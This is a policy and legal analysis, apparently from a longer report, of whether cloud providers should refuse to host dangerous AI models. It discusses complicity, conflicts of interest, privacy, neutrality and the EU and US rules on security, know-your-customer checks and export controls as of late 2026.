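A provider can reduce the risk of driving developers away by setting conditions before refusing outright. A developer that agrees to fix a safeguard or limit a model to vetted customers stays on machines the provider can monitor. For a closed model that other clouds also sell, setting conditions will often prevent more harm than being the only provider to refuse it, as long as the developer finds the conditions less burdensome than moving.

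## Whether a provider should be the one to decide

A provider may be wrong to run a dangerous model even if refusing would do little to reduce total harm. A refusal that does reduce harm may still be an abuse of power if the provider had no right to make the decision.

### The case for a duty to refuse

Cloud companies normally have a right to refuse models. Within the law and its contracts, AWS may turn a model away because it seems dangerous, because AWS needs the chips for something else, or for no stated reason. It does nothing wrong if it never uses this right. But if AWS has a duty to refuse a model, it does wrong by hosting it, even if refusing would lose it income. Heim and colleagues go beyond a right to refuse when they argue that compute providers should have ethical responsibilities for AI development and deployment as well as legal obligations.

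The basic argument for a duty is that a host shares responsibility for a model's harm if it knows the model is dangerous, profits from it and could stop running it. Knowledge and control matter most. A university that knowingly ran a dangerous model for free would have the same reason to stop. Profit matters mainly because it pays for precautions, so a company that earns billions from hosting can't easily claim testing was too expensive.

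Complicity is responsibility for taking part in someone else's wrongdoing. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz proposes that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally take part in it. He discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that no single airman made a noticeable difference to the destruction. If people were accountable only for the difference they personally made, hardly any of the airmen would have had anything to answer for. On Kutz's principle, a cloud company can't excuse itself by saying that a competitor would have hosted the model anyway.

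Kutz's principle applies better to a host's dealings with developers than to its dealings with criminals. AWS and Anthropic intentionally work together to sell Claude, so if releasing some version of Claude were reckless, AWS would share in the recklessness. But AWS has no common project with a thief who opens an account under a false name.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree that depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the helper contributes, whether the helper acts voluntarily and knowingly, and how far it shares the wrongdoer's purpose. By these measures, a host bears more responsibility for a model in its own catalogue than for one that a tenant runs on rented machines. The host chose the catalogue model, knows what it is and operates it, whereas it gives the tenant the same general-purpose service it would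 give a film studio.

A refusal would sometimes make matters worse, for example if the model moved to a less careful host. Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly. Williams thought a theory that simply requires George to take the job leaves out his integrity, meaning his connection to his deepest commitments. His argument is persuasive for a person but less so for a corporation, which has no conscience. A host should probably give the consequences more weight than George does, though its engineers may reasonably feel as he does.

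The complicity argument also applies only if the host would be taking part in a wrong. A developer that has tested its model carefully and honestly believes it is safe may be mistaken without doing anything wrong. In that case, the host's duty must come from the ordinary duty not to expose other people to unreasonable risk, which depends on how likely and how bad the harm would be and how burdensome it would be to avoid. A host therefore needs evidence of the risk before it acts, but not certainty.

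### Microsoft's licensed data centres

Microsoft's *Governing AI* suggested in 2023 that a new government regulator should weigh that evidence and license both the most capable models and the data centres that run them. To get a licence, a data centre's operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly for export controls. Developers would have to "know the cloud" they used, and could deploy the most capable models only in licensed data centres. Smaller companies could apply for a licence too, as could developers that wanted to build their own data centres.

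Under this scheme, the regulator judges the model and the host mostly checks that the developer has permission. The host might also report large training runs and, for sensitive uses, check who is using the model. Its duty to refuse would be clear but narrow, since it would only have to recognise an unlicensed model.

The proposal gives the host more to decide when AI controls critical infrastructure such as an electricity grid. The data centre's operator must then be able to intervene, as a "second and separate layer of protection", if the software controls fail. Somebody at the host would have to recognise the failure, perhaps within minutes, and no regulator could do that in advance.

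The scheme needs a way to decide which models require a licence. Microsoft called the computing power used in training an imperfect measure and wanted to move to a threshold based on what models can do, but that brings back the problem of testing them. Microsoft would also gain from the scheme, because it owns many data centres that could qualify. Interconnected made a similar point about identity checks by cloud providers, saying that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted the idea and stood to benefit from it.

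The United States has not created this regulator. Gold reports in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* that the Trump administration's March 2026 policy framework advised Congress against a single rule-making body for AI. In the meantime, there is no licence for a host to check if it wants to act responsibly.

### Private power without due process

If a host decides on its own to stop hosting a model, the developer may lose much of its business without a hearing. The US Constitution requires due process from the government but not from private companies such as Amazon. A developer can sue for breach of contract, but the contract may allow the host to suspend services it considers harmful, and a young company could run out of money before a court decides.

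A host can benefit from this power without using it. The Miami Herald's *Amazon CEO just made things uncomfortable for Anthropic* (2026) suggests that Amazon's role in June gave large cloud companies new leverage over the developers that depend on them. A developer that knows its host could raise a safety concern may be more willing to concede on price or exclusivity.

A defender of the host's power can reply that the government was hardly more orderly that month. The legal scholar Jessica Tillipman accepted that national security requires discretion but criticised "the absence of any meaningful process" in the government's action, according to Gold. Dozens of security researchers, entrepreneurs and executives signed an open letter asking for open and scientific assessments in future. Anthropic said it had not received specific details of the concern. A host that gave written reasons and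 a week to respond would have treated Anthropic better than the government did.

That reply shows that a host could act fairly, but doesn't give the host any reason to. The objection is also stronger against an unrestricted right to refuse than against a duty with stated conditions, because a host that must refuse models that fail a known test has less room to punish a developer it dislikes.

### Can a host judge a model?

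Experts who had read Amazon's finding disagreed about how serious it was. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, wrote on X that the research contained valid findings but no unique capabilities that justified such a reaction. David Sacks, the White House adviser, thought the jailbreak was clearly serious. If specialists can't agree on one finding about one model, a cloud company's sales staff are unlikely to be able to judge a whole catalogue of models.

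The largest hosts have specialists, though. Microsoft, for example, checks its own most capable models for early signs of high-risk capabilities and investigates further if it finds any, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). It could run many of the same tests on another company's model. A host doesn't have to settle every scientific question before refusing a model, just as a doctor can stop prescribing a drug after several bad reactions without knowing exactly how it causes them.

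The compute providers that know how to test models are mostly the ones that build them, so they tend to have the largest conflicts of interest when judging another developer's model. A company that only rents out chips has fewer reasons to be unfair to a developer but is much less able to assess its model.

### Hosts as investors, rivals and customers

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of three partnerships, between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on confidential documents from all five companies. The terms varied, but they gave the hosts several reasons to care about the developers' success:

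- The hosts got substantial equity and some rights to a share of revenue.
- They got some rights to be consulted, to influence decisions or to have exclusive or preferential treatment.
- The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud, which the staff call circular spending.
- The hosts could build the developers' models into their own products, so a host that refused a model might have to remove it from software it sells.

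The hosts also learned a lot about companies they compete with. Depending on the partnership, they could see technical methods, financial results and customers' usage, and the two sides could place engineers in each other's offices. One host called what it learned a "multi-year crystal ball" into the future needs of AI infrastructure, according to the FTC staff's summary. The staff also said a host might limit computing power for developers other than its partner.

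This study is evidence of motive rather than misconduct, as it contains no finding that anyone broke the law. It uses company documents only up to September 2024, and some of the terms have since changed. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) dissented in part, joined by fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak.

A host has a reason to overlook danger in a developer's model if it has invested in the developer, and to exaggerate the danger if it competes with the developer. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Gold put Anthropic's value at nearly $1 trillion in June 2026, so Amazon, with a stake of about 9%, would lose roughly $900 million for every 1% fall in that value. But anything that holds back Claude may also help Amazon's own models.

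Outsiders can still judge a host's stated safety concerns partly by whether the refusal helps or hurts its business. Refusing a model that earns it a lot of money is fairly good evidence that the host was worried, but its safety claims deserve much less trust if it refuses a rival's model while promoting its own.

A host can also give up some of the advantages that make people suspicious of it. In February 2024, Microsoft (2024) published its AI Access Principles. Redmond Channel Partner (2024) reports that Microsoft promised not to train its own models on developers' data or models, to let developers on Azure sell directly to customers, and to let them export their data to another cloud. A developer with another way to reach its customers has less to fear from an unfair refusal. However, Microsoft wrote the promises itself, and they don't cover how it would judge a rival's safety.

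### Customers who depend on the model

A developer may have done something to lose its host, but its customers usually haven't. The Miami Herald reports that the June shutdown cut off banks and government agencies that had been using the models to find flaws in their software. The FTC staff note that hospitals, transport and the financial system rely on large clouds, and cite a survey in which no startup ran its own hosting infrastructure. As such organisations build AI into their work, a host that withdraws a model may interrupt services for people who have never heard of the model.

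The best reply is that a responsible host should do most of its testing before launch, because withdrawing a model is more disruptive than declining to list it. Suppose 5,000 companies have built software on a model and each needs 60 hours to switch to another. If the host withdraws the model, they will spend 300,000 hours switching. They would have spent none of that time if the host had declined to list the model, though they would also have missed whatever it did better.

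Some dangers will only come to light later. Long notice would then protect customers, but attackers could also keep using the model. The host can reduce this problem by immediately blocking new accounts and the riskiest functions while giving established customers more time. This doesn't help if customers need the dangerous function, as banks did when looking for flaws in their software.

### Looking inside customers' work

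A host may want to see more of what its customers do so that it can refuse the right models. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that government demands for such monitoring would revive the dispute over encryption backdoors, which are deliberate ways around the protection on private data. In 2016, for example, the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would bypass the security of a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone by other means, so the courts never fully settled whether it could compel Apple to help.

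Lu separates measurements of use from judgements about a model. Providers already keep usage and billing records, so reporting them reveals little that customers had kept private from the provider. To judge whether a model could help criminals, a provider may have to inspect code or training data that the customer has encrypted, and then give an opinion that experts could dispute. A draft US rule from January 2024 blurred this distinction. It would have required providers to report certain large training runs by foreign customers if the model had capabilities that could aid cyberattacks, but it didn't specify how to determine this.

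Lu argues that forcing providers to decrypt customers' work could violate the US Constitution. It could be an unreasonable search of the customer's data, which the Fourth Amendment forbids. Making the provider write decryption software could also be compelled speech under the First Amendment, because the provider would be undermining its own public promises about privacy. Much of this is untested, and Lu acknowledges that courts have not settled how far customers can expect privacy in data they store in the cloud. Lu also acknowledges the legal scholar Orin Kerr's argument that encryption alone cannot create a constitutional right to privacy.

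An awkward consequence of her analysis is that customers might have less constitutional protection from a host that decides for itself what to refuse than from one that acts under a government mandate. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so it generally doesn't cover a search that a company makes for its own reasons. One US appeals court accepted Facebook's statement that it had an independent business purpose for scanning its platform for images of child sexual abuse. A host that inspected customers' work to enforce its own rules could make a similar argument. But if the host searched mainly to help the police, a court could treat it as the government's agent.

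Still, a host can often judge a model without reading anything private, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. The danger to privacy is greatest on bare infrastructure, where the host would have to look inside the customer's machine, and when a host monitors what individual users ask. Lu recommends limiting government demands to objective measurements and developing hardware that lets customers prove they are following the rules without revealing their data. She accepts that the easiest information to collect may be a poor measure of the actual risk. A host that follows her advice would sometimes miss a dangerous model, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for protecting the private work that thousands of companies keep on rented machines.

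### Should infrastructure be neutral?

Some people think companies that run basic infrastructure should serve every lawful customer and let governments decide what is harmful. The argument is familiar from the web. In 2017, Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, dropped the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, defended the decision but told his staff that nobody should have the power to make it. In 2022 the company compared its security services to phone service, which a phone company doesn't cut off because a customer says something vile. Within days it blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organised harassment campaigns, because it saw an immediate threat to human life.

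Cloudflare's record supports both sides. It shows how quickly a company that drops one customer comes under pressure to drop others, but also that a company committed to neutrality may still abandon it when people seem likely to die. Such a company might have done better to write that exception into its policy in advance.

Banks have faced a similar argument over closing accounts. In 2023 the private bank Coutts closed the accounts of the British politician Nigel Farage, and internal papers he obtained discussed both his political views and the bank's commercial reasons. For contracts signed since April 2026, British banks must generally give customers 90 days' notice and an explanation when they close an account. Few people think a bank should knowingly serve a money launderer, but many object when a bank turns someone away for being unpopular.

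Banks also show how a strict duty can go wrong. Suppose a bank makes $100,000 a year in profit from each of 1,000 customers in a risky line of business, but one of them is a criminal whose payments will lead to a $200 million fine. If the bank can't tell which one, it makes more money by closing all 1,000 accounts, although 999 customers have done nothing wrong. A law that punished cloud companies for hosting dangerous models, but never for refusing safe ones, would encourage them to refuse small developers in the same way.

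For AI models, neutrality makes most sense for bare infrastructure and much less for a catalogue such as Bedrock, where the host is already not neutral because it chooses which models to include. The free-speech concern is also weaker for some refusals, because a model that writes working attack software for anyone who asks harms people differently from a website that publishes hateful opinions.

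### What the proposed safeguards fix

A host could adopt limits on its own decisions, or a government could impose them. Campaigners for free expression have developed some possible limits for online content. Under the Manila Principles of 2015, companies would restrict users' content only when an independent judicial authority orders it. Under the Santa Clara Principles of 2018, platforms should publish how much content they remove, notify the people affected and offer an appeal.

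| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse only on a legal order | Private power, conflict of interest, neutrality | The government may judge badly, and dangers that no law covers go unanswered |
| Publish the criteria | Arbitrary decisions, customers' uncertainty | The host still applies the criteria to its own rivals |
| Use independent evaluators | Competence, much of the conflict of interest | Somebody must decide how much risk is acceptable, and more people gain access to the model |
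| Give notice and allow an appeal | Due process, customers' dependence | Notice is dangerous in an emergency, and an appeal to the host itself is worth little |
| Separate the security team from sales and model teams | Everyday conflicts of interest | All the teams still answer to the same chief executive and shareholders |

Waiting for a legal order avoids the most objections, but the host gives up its own judgement. This rule assumes that the state has better information and a fair procedure, and the events of June 2026 give little reason to assume either. The rule is sensible for a host that supplies only infrastructure, with an exception for immediate danger, but weak for a host that selects the models in its catalogue.

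Published criteria are useful only if they are specific. A developer cannot prepare for a rule like "We do not host dangerous models." If the rule named the test, the failing score and the time allowed for repairs, developers could prepare and outsiders could check whether the host's own models pass. But publishing a test's details also makes it easier to train a model to pass it, so the host might publish the kinds of task and keep the exact questions secret.

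In 2023, Microsoft committed to having experts independent of its product teams test its high-risk AI systems before release, a practice it took from financial services. This is only a partial model for separating teams at a host that judges other companies' models, because the host would also have to keep confidential information about a developer away from staff who build competing products. FTC staff listed how hosts share information between their cloud, investment and AI teams as an open question, so outsiders can't assume that such barriers already exist.

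None of the five safeguards does much to protect customers' privacy. Protecting it requires a separate rule limiting what the host may look at. Independent evaluators need the same rule, since they would otherwise see even more than the host does.

### A rival's model and no law

Suppose a cloud company offers a rival's model in its catalogue. The host's tests suggest that the model lets people with modest skills carry out serious cyberattacks that they couldn't manage with other available tools. The developer has run its own tests and disagrees. The host has no legal obligation either way.

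Under strict neutrality, the host would inform the developer and keep the model available. A host that acts only on legal orders would do the same, although it could also alert the authorities and ask for a decision. If they did nothing, the model would stay available. Both positions protect the developer from an unfair rival but leave potential victims unprotected by the host.

A mere right to refuse gives the host no guidance. It may drop the model, keep it or use the test results to negotiate a better contract. Microsoft's blueprint would have the host go to the regulator, but there is no regulator in this case, so the host still has no guidance.

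According to the complicity argument, the host should stop serving the model if it knows the model is this dangerous, even if two other clouds continue to sell it. Someone who cares only about consequences would first ask whether those other clouds make the refusal pointless. But the host has only a test result that the developer disputes, which isn't enough for it to know that the model is this dangerous.

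A rough calculation shows how much doubt a failed test can leave. If one in ten of the models the host tests gives attackers serious help, and the test catches 80% of these and wrongly fails 5% of the others, then out of 1,000 models it would correctly fail 80 and wrongly fail 45. A model that fails would therefore have a 64% chance of being dangerous. That is far too high to ignore, but a developer who says the model is safe would still have a better than one in three chance of being right.

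Suppose an independent laboratory runs a second test that is equally accurate and whose errors are unrelated to the host's. The chance that the model is dangerous rises to about 97% if it fails again and falls to about 27% if it passes. The second test is more useful than another month of argument between two competitors, especially since the developer has little reason to trust the host's own result.

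The host should therefore first give the developer its evidence and run the same tests on its own models. If its own model fails too, it has to treat both models alike. An independent laboratory should then repeat the tests, within perhaps two weeks. In the meantime, the host should block new customers from the functions that worry it, but existing customers with a clear defensive purpose could keep their access under closer monitoring. If the laboratory confirms the danger and the developer won't fix it, the host has a duty to stop offering the model to the public. If the laboratory doesn't confirm it, the host should lift the restrictions and say so publicly, because the developer will have lost business over a mistake.

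This procedure would sometimes delay a harmless model, and attackers who already had access might use the two weeks. It also depends on the host being willing to pay to check a decision it already wants to make. A host that provides only bare infrastructure would rarely have a test result, and it shouldn't open its tenants' machines to get one. But if a credible outsider gave it specific evidence about a tenant's model, it would have much the same duty to check the claim and act on it.

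## What the law requires, permits and forbids

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law requiring compute providers to judge whether a model is too dangerous to host. Some narrower rules require companies to protect models or identify their customers, and a few forbid them to serve certain customers. Contracts and general business law govern most other refusals.

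| Rule | Whom it binds | Effect on a compute provider | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, cybersecurity duty | Developers of the most capable models | Developers pass security demands on by contract | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Clouds and data centres, among others | Must manage security risks and report serious incidents | In force through national laws |
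| California's SB 53 | Large developers | None directly | In force since January 2026 |
| US customer identification rule | US clouds and their foreign resellers | Would have to identify foreign customers | Proposed in January 2024, not final |
| US remote-access rule | Chip suppliers and data centres abroad | Must check customers, and needs a licence to serve some of them | In force since 19 November 2026 |
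| US Remote Access Security Act | Companies that give remote access to controlled technology | Would bring cloud access under export controls | Passed by the House only |
| US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Clouds temporarily lost the models | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |
| EU AI Act, market restrictions | Developers | Could lose a model for EU customers | Available since August 2026 |
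| California's SB 1047 | Developers and operators of large clusters | Would have had to vet customers and be able to shut them down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | State and local government | Leaves private refusal alone | In force since 2025 |

### Duties to secure weights

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to protect model weights. Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a general-purpose model with systemic risk and for the model's physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company that breaches it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

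This duty binds a model's "provider", which the Act defines as the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A cloud company that only hosts Claude doesn't fit that definition. But Claude's "physical infrastructure" includes Amazon's buildings, so Anthropic answers to the Commission for locks and guards that Amazon controls. Anthropic can meet that part of the duty only by getting Amazon to promise the necessary security in a contract.

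A cloud company has the duty when it is the model's developer, as Google is with Gemini. It can also take on the duty by heavily modifying another company's model. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original, and changes like those Microsoft made to DeepSeek's R1 would probably fall far short of that.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains what "adequate" means. A developer that signs it must name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. Protection against these attackers is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. The code also asks for encryption, restricted physical access to data centres, a register of every copy of the weights and, where appropriate, confidential computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed it as developers of their own models,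 not as compute providers. The security commitment lapses for any model less capable than at least one open-weight model, which makes sense because a thief could download the better one.

Cloud providers have separate duties under the EU's NIS2 Directive, which also covers other important services such as energy and hospitals. They must manage risks to their systems, including risks from their suppliers, and give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. These duties protect model weights along with everything else on the providers' systems, but the directive sets no specific standard for weights.

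The United States has no equivalent for commercial models. Its security rules mostly depend on whether the data belongs to the government. A cloud service needs approval under the FedRAMP programme to hold most federal data, and stricter approval to hold classified data. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) reports that rules for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information were close to completion in October. They would require contractors to follow federal security standards and report breaches within 72 hours. A model trained on such information might be covered, but the ordinary commercial version of Claude probably wouldn't be.

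The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have controlled weights directly by requiring a licence to export those of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the repeal removed both the control on weights and a scheme for approving data centres abroad, subject to security conditions.

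California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft, but it doesn't require a particular level of security or put any duty on the developers' compute providers.

### Duties to know and report customers

Banks must verify a customer's identity before opening an account, a duty called know-your-customer (KYC). The US government has been trying to extend this duty to cloud providers since January 2021, when President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. The order required the Commerce Department to write rules for identifying foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

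Commerce combined the two in a draft rule for companies that rent out bare infrastructure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). (The Bureau is the part of the department that handles export controls.) The procedure would have worked like this:

1. When someone opens an account, the provider asks who the customer and its beneficial owners are and whether any of them is foreign. A beneficial owner is a person who owns at least a quarter of the customer or has substantial control over it.
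2. If the customer is foreign, the provider records its name, address, email, telephone number, source of payment and the internet addresses it connects from.
3. The provider checks these details against documents, such as a passport or company registration, or by other means.
4. If the check fails, the provider follows a written plan, which may mean refusing the account, closing it or watching it more closely.
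5. The provider keeps the records for two years after the customer closes or last uses the account.
6. Each year the provider certifies its programme to Commerce. It must also make sure that foreign companies reselling its service have one.

The department could also have ordered providers to restrict or cut off particular foreign customers or whole countries, as the law firm Blank Rome explains.

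Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* points out that the draft also covered services such as proxies and content delivery networks, which have little to do with training AI, and that it carried criminal penalties. Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University, supported identifying customers despite the proposal's limitations. They advised the department to delay the requirement to report AI training until allied countries had similar rules. This was sensible because a customer could otherwise avoid a report by renting from a foreign cloud.

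Comments on the proposed rule closed in April 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, removing the main basis for the reports on AI training. As of March 2025, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed, and Commerce doesn't appear to have finalized it since. American cloud providers therefore have no general legal duty to run this procedure.

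Even a finished rule would have given a provider only some of what it needs to refuse a model, because a customer with a valid passport and a legitimate source of payment can still have a dangerous model.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A different KYC duty arrived through export controls. US law has restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies since 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, is meant to close that gap. (It refers throughout to "Super Intelligence" because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in such documents.)

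Exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will give certain companies remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule covers companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A chip's score is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The limit is therefore around 760 H100s.

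That is a low limit. At 10^15 operations a second each and 40% of peak speed, 760 chips would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence by treating it as a small order. But the limit is easy to apply, because it is based on how much computing power customers can use at once. A provider can work that out from its contracts without measuring what the chips do.

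Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 500 H100s to a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent, and 400 to a Japanese company that is training a model for a Chinese retailer. Neither customer is based in China, but the first counts because of its parent and, on the Bureau's reading, the second counts because it is training the model for a Chinese company. Together they rent 900 chips, so the data centre needs a licence. It would also need one if the chips were in two buildings that worked as one system.

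The chip supplier must therefore ask the data centre for its KYC records, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, this is a warning sign. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the supplier must resolve it before going ahead, and Holland & Knight says the government will presume that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that even if no licence is needed, the supplier must warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one.

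A data centre must also get a licence itself if it takes on Chinese customers and crosses the limit, even if it bought its chips long before and had no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. Parties to existing arrangements have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau decides applications case by case, as it does for direct sales of certain chips to China under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

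Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that providers may need to know about their customers' customers to comply, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to this information. Some providers may also learn that they were already breaking the law, because the Bureau now says an older rule has always covered chips sent to a data centre where a restricted company rents more than half the computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's statements about such past arrangements contestable.

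The new rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia seems to fall outside it, although other controls may apply. The unfinished 2024 rule would have required the American cloud provider to identify that customer.

It is also uncertain whether Commerce has the authority for all of this. The department had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The Remote Access Security Act would give it explicit power over remote access. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate has not. WilmerHale observes that the Bureau had argued for the bill, which makes it harder to say that the Bureau already had the power.

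The bill will lapse in January, when a new Congress begins, unless the Senate acts first. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* a bipartisan push to put stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill, so Congress may settle the question another way.

### Duties to refuse

The clearest duties to refuse concern the customer or the purpose rather than the model. A provider that crosses the limit in the November rule and can't get a licence must turn customers away. Under Commerce guidance from May 2025, which also covers smaller jobs, Americans may need a licence to support training a model for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country if they know the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Advice and technical help can count as support, so a cloud provider's engineers could break the law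 without shipping anything.

Under US export law, a person who is aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and deliberately avoiding the facts is no defense. But a provider with no reason for suspicion generally doesn't have to read its customers' files.

#### The June 2026 directive and the clouds

The order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June was much wider, because it covered the models themselves. It was an "is-informed letter", which Commerce uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for something other companies may still do without one. In the letter, Commerce threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

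The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's article *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the Bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

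Neither ground fits the letter well. Mayer Brown explains that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Three published opinions from the Bureau, dated 2009 to 2014, supported the view that using software remotely isn't an export if the customer receives no code or technology. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026), by a former State Department legal adviser, also describes the controls as unprecedented.

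It is unclear how far the letter bound the cloud providers. It was addressed to Anthropic, so it covered Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. On Bedrock, AWS runs its own copy of the models and serves customers itself. No public account mentions a similar letter to AWS, Google or Microsoft. But export rules also forbid anyone to sell or service a controlled item knowing that a violation has happened or is about to happen. A cloud provider that kept serving foreigners would have risked breaking this rule, and Commerce could have sent that provider its own letter the same day. The question was never tested, because Anthropic suspended the models everywhere.

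A court may never settle the matter either. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies, which makes such a case difficult. Commerce has since lifted the controls, so a judge might also find nothing left to decide.

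Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that export controls are a blunt tool for AI because they were designed for things that cross borders. A model's weights can stay in the United States while people in other countries use the model. The November rule removed the standing control on weights, but it doesn't expressly stop Commerce from restricting a model by letter. It also allows the Bureau to send such letters about data centres. With a day's notice, the Bureau could therefore forbid a host to serve someone, under a rule the host could not have read beforehand.

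#### Europe's power to restrict a model

The EU has a more orderly procedure. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Before doing so, it can demand access to the model to evaluate it, and it can hold talks in which the developer may offer binding commitments instead. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request. It gained these powers on 2 August 2026.

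The request again goes to the developer. If the Commission asked Anthropic to withdraw a version of Claude, Anthropic would have to stop supplying it in the EU, and the cloud providers would presumably drop it there because of their contracts. The Act defines a "distributor" as a company that makes an AI system available, and it distinguishes a system from its underlying model. National authorities can order distributors to withdraw a dangerous system, but whether that power covers a model offered on its own in a catalogue like Bedrock's is untested.

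#### SB 1047

California's legislature came closer to giving hosts a direct role. SB 1047, which it passed in 2024, would have applied to anyone operating a very large cluster, defined partly by a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. That is 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations a second each. When a customer rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

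- identify the customer and its business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep the records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

The last duty required operators to be able to shut a customer down, but the bill didn't specify when they should do so. That decision would still have depended on a court order, a contract term or their own judgement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, left out the duties on cluster operators.

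### Freedom to refuse, and its limits

#### Contracts

A provider can normally refuse a model on its own judgement before it signs a contract with the customer. After that, its right to refuse depends first on the contract's terms. AWS's standard customer agreement has long let it suspend an account immediately if the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else, and end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. AWS could plausibly use the suspension clause against a model that writes attack software.

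The largest developers don't rent on standard terms. Neither Anthropic nor Amazon would have signed their long-term deal if the other could leave within a month. If Amazon stopped hosting Claude for a reason the contract doesn't allow, it could owe damages and lose Anthropic's minimum payments. A provider that wants the right to refuse a dangerous model should therefore write it into the contract at the start, when the developer still has other offers. A host acting under a government order is safer, since contracts generally don't oblige anyone to break the law.

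#### Liability

The threat of lawsuits gives a host only limited reason to refuse a risky model. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by providing the same services to the attackers' organisation as to everyone else. A provider of bare infrastructure could argue much the same. The argument is weaker for AWS's Bedrock service, where AWS chose the model and runs it, particularly if AWS knew that a certain customer was using it for crime.

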